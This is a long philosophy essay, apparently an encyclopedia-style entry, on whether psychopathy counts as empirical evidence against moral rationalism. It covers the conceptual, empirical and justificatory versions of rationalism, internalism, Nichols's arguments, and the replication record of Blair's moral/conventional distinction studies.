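# Psychopathy as an Empirical Test of Moral Rationalism

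## What does moral rationalism claim, and why test it on psychopaths?

Moral rationalism is a family of views on which moral judgment, or the authority of moral requirements, comes from reason. Its main rival is sentimentalism, the view that emotions are essential to moral judgment. Psychopathy is a personality disorder. Psychopaths lie, manipulate and act recklessly, and they feel little guilt or empathy, though they have no delusions and can seem sensible in conversation. Philosophers have used them to test moral rationalism because, if morality comes from reason, it is hard to explain how someone can reason well, know what other people call wrong and not care.

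The modern picture of the psychopath goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Cleckley worked at a state hospital in Georgia. According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, about an eighth of his patients there fitted no existing diagnosis. They talked normally and passed their mental examinations, but their records showed that they could not lead normal lives. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* reproduces Cleckley's description of one of these men, who was sharply intelligent but could take no interest in the tragedy or joy of other people, in literature or in life. Goodness, evil, love and horror did not move him, and he could not see that they moved anyone else. Nobody could explain this to him, because he had nothing in his own experience to compare it with. Cleckley wrote that the man "can repeat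 the words and say glibly that he understands" but has no way of discovering that he does not.

Cleckley compared this patient to a color-blind person, who judges distances and shades of gray as well as anybody and has trouble only when a task depends on color. He also called the condition "semantic aphasia", by analogy with the loss of language after brain damage, because the psychopath can still use words but doesn't grasp their meaning. The comparison with color-blindness has shaped most later discussion. Cleckley thought the patient also missed beauty and humor, so the deficit extended beyond morality. Since there was nothing wrong with what the patient said, Cleckley had to infer the missing understanding from how the man lived. The color-blindness is therefore a hypothesis, and a rationalist can propose another.

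Another of Cleckley's cases can be read in two ways. Max, a veteran and boxer whose story The New Republic retells, declared himself an artist while confined and gave the staff religious figures he had modeled from chewed bread. He asked for leave to buy paints, then for a private studio, then for parole, and got all three. Soon after his release, he got into a bar fight and beat his wife. One reading is that Max planned well but lacked any concern for others. The other is that winning his freedom by a patient scheme and throwing it away at once was poor reasoning by anybody's standard. Cleckley's sixteen diagnostic criteria allow both readings, since they include the absence of irrational thinking as well as poor judgment and a failure to learn from experience.

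### Three rationalist claims

Moral rationalism covers several claims, and evidence about psychopaths bears on them differently. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May describes the tradition as a package that includes a thesis about how people arrive at moral judgments and a thesis about how moral facts can be known. For the debate about psychopaths, it is useful to distinguish a claim about concepts, a claim about human psychology and a claim about what reason in fact demands.

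*Conceptual rationalism* is the claim that giving reasons to any rational agent is part of the concept of a moral requirement. A chess club's rule against talking during play applies to every visitor, but a visitor who cares nothing for chess or for the members may have no reason to keep quiet. Conceptual rationalists think that moral words work differently. On their view, someone who says that a guard was wrong to torture a prisoner but had no reason at all not to do it has not grasped what "wrong" means. Because the claim is only about meaning, it could be true even if nothing were morally required of anyone, just as the concept of a witch includes magical powers although there are no witches.

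*Empirical rationalism* is the psychological claim that people's capacity for moral judgment derives from their rational capacities. Suppose a woman dies because a colleague put poison in her coffee. An onlooker condemns the colleague, then learns that he mistook the poison for sugar and withdraws most of the condemnation. Empirical rationalists think the judgment changed because the onlooker inferred what the colleague intended and applied a rule about intentional harm. The inference need not be slow or conscious. May (2018) points out in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that people often base a belief on other beliefs without noticing, and that this still counts as reasoning.

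*Justificatory rationalism* is the claim that acting immorally is contrary to reason, whatever people's psychology is like. For example, a man might borrow money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Rationalists in the tradition of Immanuel Kant argue that this involves a kind of inconsistency, because he relies on other people's trust in promises while exempting himself from the practice that makes that trust possible. Other rationalists, called constitutivists, try to derive moral norms from what it is to be an agent. On either view, the borrower has made a mistake in reasoning about what to do, even if he feels no discomfort and never realizes it.

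Someone could accept empirical rationalism and reject justificatory rationalism, by holding that people reach their moral judgments through inference but that a clever villain who ignores those judgments commits no error. The reverse combination is also possible. The conceptual and justificatory claims, however, are connected, and Zarpentine uses that connection in *Michael Smith, Rationalism, and the Moral Psychology of Psychopathy*. The paper's target is Michael Smith, a philosopher who defends rationalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and Zarpentine's "substantive claim" is close to what is here called justificatory rationalism. If a moral requirement must, by its very concept, give every rational agent a reason, and no supposed requirement does so because a fully rational person could be indifferent to all of them, then nothing fits the concept and there are no substantive moral truths.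 Anyone who accepts that no supposed requirement gives every rational agent a reason, but wants to keep moral truths, must therefore give up the conceptual claim. Zarpentine concludes that evidence against the substantive claim gives some reason to reject the conceptual claim as well, though not a decisive one, since a conceptual rationalist could accept that nothing is really right or wrong.

### What sentimentalists claim instead

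Sentimentalists oppose empirical rationalism. They think judging something right or wrong is like judging it beautiful. May illustrates the comparison by noting that a person can accept that Tehran is the capital of Iran without feeling anything about it, but it is harder to imagine someone who truly believes that Yosemite Valley is breathtakingly beautiful and has never felt any awe. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher from whom much of the sentimentalist tradition descends, asked readers to examine any vicious action and predicted that they would not find the vice until they looked inward and found a feeling of disapproval.

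Sentimentalism has stronger and weaker versions. Jesse Prinz holds that emotions constitute moral judgments, so that judging an act wrong is partly being in an emotional state. Shaun Nichols makes the weaker claim that moral judgment is grounded in emotional responses. Both can accept that people reason about morality. On any account, the onlooker in the poisoning case has to work out what the colleague believed. But sentimentalists hold that inference with no basis in feeling would never produce a moral judgment.

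In May's example, engineers build an android that has no emotions but has goals, general powers of learning and an understanding of other minds. They put it among social creatures whose rules it can learn. Rationalists expect that it could come to judge that cruelty is wrong, much as it could come to know geometry. Sentimentalists reply that its judgments would be derivative at best. They compare the android, as Cleckley compared the psychopathic patient, to a person blind from birth who correctly says that ripe bananas are yellow but relies on what sighted people have seen.

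May (2018) sets a demanding standard for establishing sentimentalism. Sentimentalists need evidence that feelings are causally necessary or sufficient for judging an act wrong, apart from the beliefs that usually accompany those feelings. Showing that people feel anger or disgust when they make such judgments is not enough, because people care about morality and the feeling might follow the judgment. Psychopaths can help test whether feelings are necessary by showing whether moral judgment is also missing when the feelings are missing.

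### Moral judgment and motivation

A separate dispute concerns the link between moral judgment and motivation. *Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, though other desires can outweigh that motivation. If a woman judges that she ought to return a lost wallet and feels some motivation to do so, but keeps it because of a stronger desire, she is not a counterexample. Most wrongdoing is like this, so a long criminal record does not by itself show that internalism is false.

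Internalists disagree about how tight the connection is:

- On the unconditional form, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it.
- On the conditional form, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational, that is, fails to respond in her will to what she herself thinks she should do.

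The standard example in favor of the weaker, conditional form is depression. A severely depressed man may believe that he ought to call his sick mother and yet feel no inclination to do it. His belief seems sincere, but his depression seems to keep it from motivating him as it normally would.

*Externalism* denies both forms of internalism. Externalists grant that moral judgments usually move people, but they explain this by something separate from the judgment, such as sympathy or a standing desire to do what is right. A person who lacked it could make moral judgments as well as anyone else without being moved by them or making any mistake in reasoning.

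These views disagree about the *amoralist*, someone who makes moral judgments and is not moved by them at all. Unconditional internalists hold that amoralists are impossible, and that anyone who appears to be one must either feel a faint motivation or fail to make a real moral judgment. He may use "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, which philosophers call an inverted-commas judgment. Conditional internalists hold that amoralists can exist, but that each of them is irrational in some respect. Externalists hold that an amoralist could be rational.

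Smith derives conditional internalism from the conceptual rationalist's claim that to judge an act morally required is to judge that there is reason to do it, together with the premise that rational people are moved by their own judgments about what they have reason to do. (Smith calls the result the practicality requirement, and Zarpentine treats it as a rationalist claim in its own right.) A rational amoralist would therefore count against conceptual rationalism too. Prinz's kind of sentimentalism leads toward unconditional internalism instead, because if a moral judgment consists partly of emotion, and emotions move people, then the motivation comes with the judgment.

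### Why psychopaths?

Philosophers have invented amoralists for decades, but an invented case settles little. The externalist describes a man who sincerely judges that theft is wrong but feels nothing, and the internalist replies that nobody could fit the description. With an actual person, researchers can check the description, at least in principle. They can test whether he distinguishes moral rules from other rules, whether he responds at all to another person's distress, and how well he plans.

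Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, calls psychopaths "ideal candidates" for testing whether moral theories are psychologically plausible, but disputes the usual argument against rationalism. According to that argument, psychopaths feel no guilt, remorse or empathy and appear to be perfectly rational. If so, their immorality must come from the missing emotions, which favors sentimentalism over rationalism. Nichols gave the best-known version of this argument. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, replies that rationalist accounts of moral judgment are compatible with the evidence behind it. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, distinguishes two rationalist defenses. The first, which Maibom adopts, is that psychopaths' conduct is due mainly to defects of reasoning. The second, which Coates prefers, is that emotions are part of how people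 respond to the norms of reason, so an emotional defect can also be a rational one.

The same psychopath cannot be evidence both against internalism and for sentimentalism over empirical rationalism. Refuting internalism requires psychopaths who make full moral judgments and remain unmoved, while supporting sentimentalism requires psychopaths whose moral judgments are defective because their emotions are. Sackris collects philosophers' views on this point, and they agree even across the divide between sentimentalists and rationalists. Prinz, a sentimentalist, thinks that psychopaths only seem to comprehend morality, and Smith, a rationalist, thinks that they do not really make moral judgments, or not in the way other people do. If they are right, psychopaths are no threat to internalism.

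Psychopathy also begins early in life, which limits what it can show about emotion. May (2018) allows that feelings may be necessary for normal moral development but denies that mature adults need them to make moral judgments. If a psychopath who has lacked guilt and compassion since childhood makes abnormal moral judgments, the reason may be that adults need these emotions to judge, or that children need them to learn how.

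### Whom researchers count as a psychopath

Psychopathy is not an official psychiatric diagnosis. According to Noba's *Psychopathy*, a psychology teaching text, the first two editions of the American diagnostic manual followed Cleckley's conception, and the third replaced it with antisocial personality disorder, whose criteria are mostly behaviors such as fighting, stealing and repeated rule-breaking. May treats psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder as roughly the same condition. But Noba reports that psychopathy experts object to the newer diagnosis because it gives little coverage to charm, selfishness and shallow feeling, which are the traits that interest philosophers. *The Great American Disorder* (Heilskov, 2026) observes that the concept has survived almost half a century outside the manuals, partly through research in forensic psychiatry.

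In that research, a psychopath is usually someone with a high score on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed from Cleckley's description. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital files, and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it partly applies, and 2 if it clearly applies. Totals run from 0 to 40, and the usual research cut-off in North America is 30.

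The items fall into two broad groups, which psychologists call factors:

- The interpersonal and affective factor covers traits such as glib charm, grandiosity, lying, lack of remorse and callousness.
- The impulsive and antisocial factor covers traits such as irresponsibility, poor self-control, early behavior problems and a varied criminal record.

According to Noba, the two factors correlate at about .5, so they share roughly a quarter of their variance. People high on the interpersonal and affective factor tend toward narcissism, low empathy and planned aggression. People high on the other factor tend toward impulsiveness, angry aggression and drug problems. The affective items matter most for a test of sentimentalism, but the total score mixes them with everything else. A prisoner can lose ten points and still reach the cutoff of 30, so he could in theory score zero on both remorse and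 empathy and still qualify as a psychopath. This is one of several reasons to doubt that the checklist picks out a single condition. It also picks out a rougher sort of person than Cleckley had in mind. Noba notes that it gives little weight to the poise and apparent good adjustment of his patients, and that high scorers have more in common with the cold, predatory criminals whom other writers of his time described.

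In many studies of psychopathy, researchers give a questionnaire to students or other volunteers instead of assessing prisoners with a checklist. They test whether people with more psychopathic traits answer moral questions differently. One common questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, has 154 items in eight scales. Another, the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, has 58 items and gives separate scores for boldness, meanness and disinhibition.

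Such studies are cheaper and can be much larger, but they mostly measure variation among people who are nowhere near the threshold for psychopathy. The New Republic puts the share of psychopaths in the American population at a little under 1 percent, so a sample of 300 students would contain fewer than three if students were typical. The studies also rely on what volunteers report about themselves, with no file to check it against, and lying is one of the traits in question. A high total score can also reflect fairly benign traits, so a bold, cheerful student may outscore a callous one. On the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, the fearless dominance factor is associated with higher well-being and less anxiety, and it is uncorrelated with the other main factor, self-centered impulsivity.

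Prison studies also have weaknesses. Their samples are small, they compare psychopaths only with other offenders, and prisoners may know that parole boards use the checklist, which gives them a motive to sound as moral as they can. But only these studies include people with the severe lack of guilt and empathy on which the philosophical argument depends. A null result or a weak correlation among students would therefore be little evidence for or against rationalism.

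### What each view predicts

The views differ in what evidence would count against them. Internalists claim that amoralists are impossible, so a single well-documented case would refute them. Externalists claim only that amoralists are possible, so a failure to find any would weaken their case without proving them wrong. Empirical rationalism and sentimentalism are claims about how human minds generally work, so the pattern across many people matters more than any one case.

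| View | Moral judgment in psychopaths | Motivation | Reasoning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual rationalism | No direct prediction | No motivation only where judgment or rationality fails | No direct prediction | Competent speakers who find no contradiction in "wrong, but he had no reason not to"; a rational amoralist |
| Empirical rationalism | Defective only where reasoning is defective | No direct prediction | Faulty, if moral judgment is faulty | Sound reasoning together with defective moral judgment |
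| Justificatory rationalism | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | A mistake somewhere whenever they act immorally | A wrongdoer who makes no error of fact or reasoning |
| Sentimentalism | Defective or borrowed from others, as far as the relevant emotions are missing | Weak or absent | Possibly sound | Normal moral judgments in people who have never had the relevant emotions |
| Internalism, unconditional | Not genuine, if they are wholly unmoved | Present whenever the judgment is genuine | No direct prediction | One genuine moral judgment with no motivation at all |
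| Internalism, conditional | Possibly genuine | Absent only in the practically irrational | Faulty in anyone who judges and is unmoved | One genuine, unmotivating judgment in a practically rational person |
| Externalism | Possibly genuine | Possibly absent | Possibly sound | Apparent amoralists who, on inspection, always prove insincere, irrational or slightly moved |

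## How does Nichols argue from psychopaths against rationalism?

Nichols gives two arguments against rationalism in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). The first is against conceptual rationalism, especially Smith's version, and relies on what ordinary speakers say about an imaginary psychopath. The second is against empirical rationalism and relies on findings about real psychopaths in prison. An objection to one argument usually doesn't undermine the other.

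### The argument about concepts

Some claims are true because of what their words mean. Montello (2011), in *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation*, gives the example of someone who hears that Sarah is barren and asks how many months pregnant she is. His question shows that he has misunderstood "barren". Smith thinks moral judgment and motivation are connected in a similar way. On his account, people master a concept by coming to treat certain claims about it as platitudes. One platitude about moral judgment, he thinks, is that people who make moral judgments are motivated accordingly, unless weakness of will or something like it interferes. Smith concludes that a psychopath who calls an act wrong but, without any such interference, has no motivation to avoid it does not mean what other people mean by "wrong".

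Smith's claim is partly about what ordinary speakers take for granted, so Nichols asked some of them. His argument runs as follows:

1. If Smith's conceptual rationalism is true, it is a platitude that moral judgments move rational people.
2. If that is a platitude, ordinary speakers will deny that a rational but wholly unmoved psychopath really understands that hurting others is wrong.
3. Most ordinary speakers say that he does understand it.
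4. So it is not a platitude, and Smith's conceptual rationalism is false.

The evidence for the third step came from 26 undergraduates with no training in philosophy. They read about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money and has no emotional reaction to hurting others. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, 22 of the 26 students (85 percent) said yes.

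Nichols also described Bill, a mathematician who has no emotional reaction to hurting people either. Bill never hurts anyone, because he thinks that it would be irrational and that any rational person would agree. A rationalist might expect people to credit Bill with moral understanding, but Doris and Stich report in *As a Matter of Fact* that a slight majority did not. They take the two results to suggest that the ordinary concept of moral judgment does not include Smith's platitude. However, the two cases are not fully comparable, because John says that hurting others is wrong, whereas Bill only thinks it irrational. Many things are irrational without being wrong, such as believing a contradiction, so a conceptual rationalist can agree that Bill has not shown any grasp of "wrong".

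The result for John has not been replicated. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) asked 93 people the same question, word for word, on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 48 percent said that John understands. Of 40 American college students, 50 percent said so. Combining these two samples with Nichols's original gives about 55 percent.

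In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund (2013) used a milder story. Anna watches a television program about a famine and has no motivation to give money. They asked 176 people, nearly all students, whether Anna could still think she is morally required to give, and they varied the story's description of her mental state.

| Study | Unmoved person | What respondents had to say yes or no to | Respondents | Yes |
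|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols | John, a psychopath | He really understands that hurting others is wrong | 26 | 85% |
| Björnsson and colleagues, online | John, a psychopath | The same | 93 | 48% |
| Björnsson and colleagues, students | John, a psychopath | The same | 40 | 50% |
| Strandberg and Björklund | Anna, a psychopath | She could think she is morally required to give | 175 | 42% |
| Strandberg and Björklund | Anna, apathetic | The same | 175 | 60% |
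| Strandberg and Björklund | Anna, deeply depressed | The same | 175 | 79% |
| Strandberg and Björklund | Anna, healthy and functioning normally | The same | 176 | 79% |

The answers about a healthy Anna are worse for Smith than the answers about John. Most people thought that a healthy woman could judge that she ought to give and have no motivation to do it. If functioning normally includes being practically rational, Smith has to say that this is impossible. Most people denied that Anna could make such a judgment only when she was described as a psychopath. Conditional internalists would expect the reverse, since they allow unmotivated moral judgments only in people whose minds are not working properly. The negative answers came mostly from participants who had never studied philosophy, who said no by 58 to 31, while those who had studied some split almost evenly. People seem to have doubts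 about psychopaths in particular, perhaps because they already suspect that psychopaths don't grasp morality. Their answers about a psychopath are therefore a poor test of a supposed platitude about everyone.

The story about John has other faults. Richard Joyce, a philosopher who replied to Nichols in 2008, pointed out that nothing in it establishes that John is practically rational, since someone of normal intelligence can be practically irrational. Smith accepts that irrational people can make moral judgments without being moved, so a student can credit John with moral understanding without disagreeing with Smith. Björnsson and colleagues add that the story does not clearly rule out that John feels a faint reluctance to hurt people, which is all the motivation most internalists require. They also suspect that readers want to hold a killer responsible and so credit him with whatever responsibility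 requires, including moral understanding.

They also object to the word "understands", because internalism is a claim about what people judge or believe. In further surveys, with stories that spelled out the lack of motivation, people were more willing to say that an unmoved person understands that an act is wrong than that he believes it. They conclude that a majority have some internalist conception of moral belief. This is hard to reconcile with the answers about Anna, even though Strandberg and Björklund worked on both studies. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* offers the possible explanation that ordinary people recognize two kinds of belief, thick and thin, and that philosophers on the two sides of the dispute have been talking past each other. One respondent might say that John believes stealing is wrong because he accepts it as a fact, and another might deny it because John doesn't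 take it to heart.

A survey can count against a supposed conceptual truth more easily than it can support one. Someone who hears that a woman grew up in Paris and speaks no French may doubt the story even though it contains no contradiction. Similarly, people may doubt that an unmoved person really thinks stealing is wrong simply because most people who think so are moved. So even if everyone doubted John, that would not prove that motivation is part of the concept.

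Positive answers are better evidence, but Smith has a reply to them too. On his account, the platitudes that define a concept are those that fit together in the largest consistent set, and a quick answer to a questionnaire may conflict with other things the respondent believes. Doris and Stich answer that what people would say after reflection is itself an empirical question, and that Smith has supported his answer only with his own intuitions. The surveys don't refute Smith, but they are awkward for him, because about half of those who read about John did not apply the supposed platitude.

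### The argument by elimination

Even if every student had agreed about John, that would reveal nothing about how real psychopaths think. Nichols's argument against empirical rationalism starts from experiments on them, and it works by ruling out one explanation of their moral failings in favor of another:

1. Psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is defective.
2. If empirical rationalism is true, this defect comes from a defect in their rational capacities.
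3. Their rational capacities, in particular their intelligence and their ability to take another person's perspective, are normal.
4. Their emotional responses to other people's suffering are abnormal.
5. So the defect in moral judgment probably comes from the emotional abnormality, and empirical rationalism is probably false.

For the first premise, Nichols relied on the psychologist James Blair, who reported in 1995 that psychopaths in British prisons failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Doris and Stich note that autistic children and children with Down syndrome had relatively little trouble with the distinction. This helps Nichols because autistic children often find it hard to work out what other people are thinking, and most children with Down syndrome have some intellectual disability. If these children can draw the distinction, poor perspective-taking or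 low intelligence would not explain the psychopaths' failure, even if psychopaths had these problems.

The evidence for an emotional abnormality is physiological. Most people react in much the same way to a slide of someone with terrible injuries as to a slide of an angry man with a weapon. Psychopaths react normally to the threat but unusually weakly to the injuries. Nichols thinks this weak response to distress stops them from seeing moral wrongs as special, which fits his view that moral judgment depends on rules backed by feeling.

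Each premise depends on a different kind of evidence:

- Whether psychopaths' moral judgment is defective depends on whether later researchers could repeat Blair's result, and on how psychopaths answer other moral questions, such as sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. If they answer as other people do, there is no defect for either side to explain.
- Whether their reason is normal depends on tests of planning, attention and self-control as well as intelligence. Montello sides with Maibom here and argues that psychopaths have rational deficits alongside their emotional ones.
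- Whether their emotions are abnormal depends on studies of how they respond to distress, and also on whether the checklist picks out a single condition. If it doesn't, the prisoners who respond weakly to distress may not be the ones who judge abnormally.
- Whether the emotional abnormality causes the defective judgment depends partly on people who lack empathy but are not psychopaths. If some of them judge normally, missing empathy cannot be the whole explanation.

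Nichols's least supported premise is that psychopaths reason normally. He rules out defects in two rational capacities, but rationalists can appeal to others. A psychopath may score well on an intelligence test and be good at guessing what his victims think, yet be unable to weigh a future prison sentence against immediate pleasure. Doris and Stich, who are sympathetic to Nichols, accept that a fuller understanding of psychopathy might reveal some rational disability. But they think rationalists have to identify it, and they doubt that anyone will.

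The argument also assumes that a defect is either emotional or rational but not both, and Coates rejects this assumption. If he is right, Nichols does not show that psychopaths' reason is sound by showing that their emotions are abnormal. Doris and Stich themselves say that the dispute requires conceptual work on the boundary between reason and emotion.

Doris and Stich also use Nichols's explanation against internalism. They say that if psychopaths have no rational disability, then a substantial class of people are rational and make moral judgments but are unmoved by them. But if Nichols is right that psychopaths' moral judgment is defective, the judgments that fail to move them may not be moral ones. Nichols's argument about John avoids this difficulty only because John is fictional.

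The philosopher Adina Roskies tries to avoid this problem by using a different group, patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Many of them led exemplary lives before they were hurt. Doris and Stich report that these patients do as well as other people on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning, and give the usual verdicts about hypothetical cases. Yet they often fail to act on those verdicts. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, goes up when something startles them but typically not when they see emotionally charged pictures. Roskies infers that they make genuine moral judgments without being motivated by them. The case for genuine judgment is stronger for these patients than for psychopaths, since the patients presumably learned their moral concepts in the normal way. But they also make disastrous business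 and personal decisions, so a conditional internalist can reply that they are practically irrational.

### From psychology to justification

Joyce argues in *What neuroscience can (and cannot) contribute to metaethics* (2008) that facts about psychopaths do not count against justificatory rationalism. Even if Nichols is right that people would not make moral judgments without emotion, a person who acts immorally may still be making a mistake. Suppose people learn that red is not "due" after a run of black only because losing money hurts. A man who felt no such pain would never learn this, but his bet would still rest on a fallacy. Likewise, there may be a reason to avoid cruelty even if a psychopath does not see it because he lacks compassion.

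Joyce argues that research on the brain or on psychopaths is the wrong kind of evidence against justificatory rationalism, but he doesn't defend rationalism because he believes in it. Katz (2008), in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, describes him as thinking that morality is always mistaken when it makes demands on people that don't derive from their own desires or institutional commitments.

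Nichols later tried to draw a conclusion about justification from psychology. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), he imagines Martians who are intelligent, rational and well informed but don't share human emotions, and who see nothing wrong with torturing puppies. He argues that we have no independent basis for calling human emotions the right ones, so our condemnation of torture is justified only relative to creatures with emotions like ours. Russell Blackford, in a commentary for the IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, accepts the argument and adds that evolution can't settle which emotions are right, because even if compassion helped our ancestors reproduce, that wouldn't make it objectively better to have.

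Psychopaths give Nichols some evidence that creatures with different emotions would make different moral judgments, but much less evidence that those creatures would be free of error. A justificatory rationalist will say that the Martians have missed a reason, however well they do physics. Describing them as fully rational from the start assumes that she is wrong. Nichols therefore needs an account of rationality that she accepts and that doesn't already include being moral.

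Zarpentine finds such an account in Smith's own theory. According to Smith, a person has a reason to do whatever she would want to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes working her desires into a systematic and justifiable whole. He adds that claims about reasons are true only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. This makes psychology relevant again, because even one fully rational person who was indifferent to morality would prevent that convergence. Zarpentine argues that some psychopaths may be such people, since their deficiency is in feeling and not in reasoning. If so, moral requirements are not requirements of reason in Smith's sense, which also casts doubt on his conceptual claim.

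Smith could reply that a psychopath's desires don't form a justifiable whole. But those desires might be selfish and still perfectly systematic, and he can't call them unjustifiable merely because they leave out concern for other people, since the dispute is about whether a fully rational person would have that concern.

Smith's other possible reply is that the psychopath is intellectually arrogant. Nearly everyone disagrees with him about what there is reason to do, and he can't explain why his opinion should count for more than theirs. Zarpentine answers that this assumes rational people would converge, which Smith admits is not guaranteed. Smith cites the growing consensus against slavery and in favor of women's rights as evidence that moral argument leads people to agree. But Zarpentine cites the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that sad and sentimental stories did more to bring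 about such changes than any growth in knowledge. If Rorty is right, a psychopath could reasonably regard the consensus as a fact about other people's feelings.

Zarpentine shows that Smith can't simply fall back on Joyce's reply, but this doesn't establish that there are actual counterexamples. Smith's theory is about what a psychopath would want if he had all the relevant true beliefs and deliberated correctly, a condition no one has ever met. Blair's results show how some psychopaths in prison respond as they are. A psychopath would break the convergence only if he remained indifferent after meeting Smith's condition, and neither an intelligence test nor his response to a slide of an injured person can show whether he would.

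## Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention?

Nichols's argument by elimination starts from Blair's report that psychopaths failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. If psychopaths can make this distinction, Nichols loses his main evidence that their moral judgment is defective.

Blair took his method from Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who in the 1970s began studying how children understand rules. In the moral/conventional task, a researcher describes several acts that break moral rules and several that break conventions, then asks the same questions about each act. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, list four questions from this research. The table gives the typical answers to these questions for a child who hits a classmate and a child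 who speaks in class without raising a hand.

| Question | Hitting a classmate | Speaking without raising a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do this? | No | No |
| How bad is it, from 1 to 10? | Very bad | Not so bad |
| Why is it bad? | It hurts the other child | It's against the class rules |
| If the teacher said that anybody could do it, would it be OK? | No | Yes |

The first question doesn't separate the two acts, because both break a rule. The fourth matters most, because it tests whether the act is wrong only because someone in charge has forbidden it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three say a teacher's permission makes it fine to talk in class but not to hit.

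Dolan and Fullam give one point for each "no" to the fourth question. There are four moral stories and four conventional ones, so each person gets two scores between 0 and 4. Most people score high on the moral stories and low on the conventional ones. Someone who misses the distinction can score low on both, treating hitting like a breach of convention, or high on both, treating talking in class like a moral wrong.

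### Blair's ten patients

In his 1995 study, Blair compared ten men in secure psychiatric care, whom he had classified as psychopaths from their files, with inmates who were not psychopaths. He tested them with stories about school. In the moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher.

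Blair expected the psychopaths to score low on both kinds of story. He thought that people learn to treat harm as special because other people's distress disturbs them, so a man without that reaction should see hitting as no different from any other forbidden act. But the psychopaths tended to score high on both. They said that even the conventional breaches would be wrong if the teacher allowed them. They were also less likely than the comparison group to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad.

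Blair still thought the men had failed to grasp the distinction. He argued that they wanted to be released, so they tried to show that they had reformed by insisting that all rules must be obeyed. On his reading, they treated every rule this way because they couldn't tell which ones would stay binding without an authority behind them.

The comparison group was also locked up, which counts in Blair's favor. Those men presumably wanted to look reformed too, yet they distinguished the two kinds of rule better. But the groups may not have been equally inclined to fake their answers, since pathological lying is on the psychopathy checklist. A psychopath who understood the distinction could have given the same strict answers because he thought they would impress the staff. Levy mentions another possibility, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones. We can't tell from the high scores alone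 which explanation is right. The men's silence about victims is harder to explain as faking, because a man who wanted to sound reformed had every reason to mention the person who got hurt.

The sample was also very small. Sackris points out that only six of the ten psychopaths did not make the distinction the way the comparison group did. Even in a random sample of ten psychopaths, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, and this sample was not random, since all ten were white men in custody. Blair also left out four of the checklist's 20 items. The men's adjusted scores averaged 31.6, but he did not report how many fell below the usual cutoff of 30.

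### Did every replication fail?

Sackris writes that attempts to replicate Blair's result have failed "without exception" and cites five studies. But two of them did not use the moral/conventional task, so they could not test whether his result replicates. In one, researchers asked psychopaths about moral dilemmas. In the other, published in 1997, Blair and three colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men imprisoned for murder or manslaughter and found a weak response to distress, like the one Nichols cites. This result was positive, but it concerned emotion rather than moral judgment.

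Sackris may have confused this paper with another that Blair published in the same year, in which he gave the task to children with psychopathic traits. Dolan and Fullam summarize that study and a larger one that Blair and others published in 2001. In both, children with more of these traits gave much the same answers as other children about whether the acts were permissible and how serious they were. But they distinguished less between the two kinds of act when the researchers asked them to imagine that the rule no longer applied. They referred to victims as often as other children did in the 1997 study, but less often in the larger one. These results support part of what Blair found in adults. The children noticed that an act was against the rules but were less sure that hitting would stay wrong without a rule, or that talking would become acceptable.

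Dolan and Fullam's own study, which Sackris also counts as a failure, was a partial replication. They used Blair's eight stories to test 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offenders' institutions in northwest England. All the boys had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules or harm others. Dolan and Fullam scored them on a youth version of the psychopathy checklist and divided them into low, medium and high scorers.

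While the ordinary rules applied, the high, medium and low scorers distinguished moral from conventional breaches equally well. When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers distinguished them less than the medium scorers did. This is weak support for Blair, because if the distinction weakens as psychopathy increases, the clearest contrast should be between the high and low groups. The minimum score for the high group was also 25 points, well below what researchers require to classify an adult as a psychopath, and even the low scorers were young offenders with a serious behavior disorder. A comparison with ordinary teenagers might have shown a larger difference.

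The high scorers also leaned in the opposite direction from Blair's adults. Compared with the low scorers, they tended to regard both kinds of breach as more permissible, and they rated the conventional ones as less serious. Dolan and Fullam kept the answers confidential from the institutions' staff, so the boys had less to gain by sounding strict. Their leniency therefore fits Blair's suggestion that his patients were strict for show. But the boys were also much younger, and teenagers may have less patience with a rule about talking in class.

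### Taking away the reason to sound strict

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed a version of the task in which sounding strict would not help. They gave 109 incarcerated offenders a list of wrongful acts, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out that half. The offenders could not put every act in that category because they knew that half belonged in the other one.

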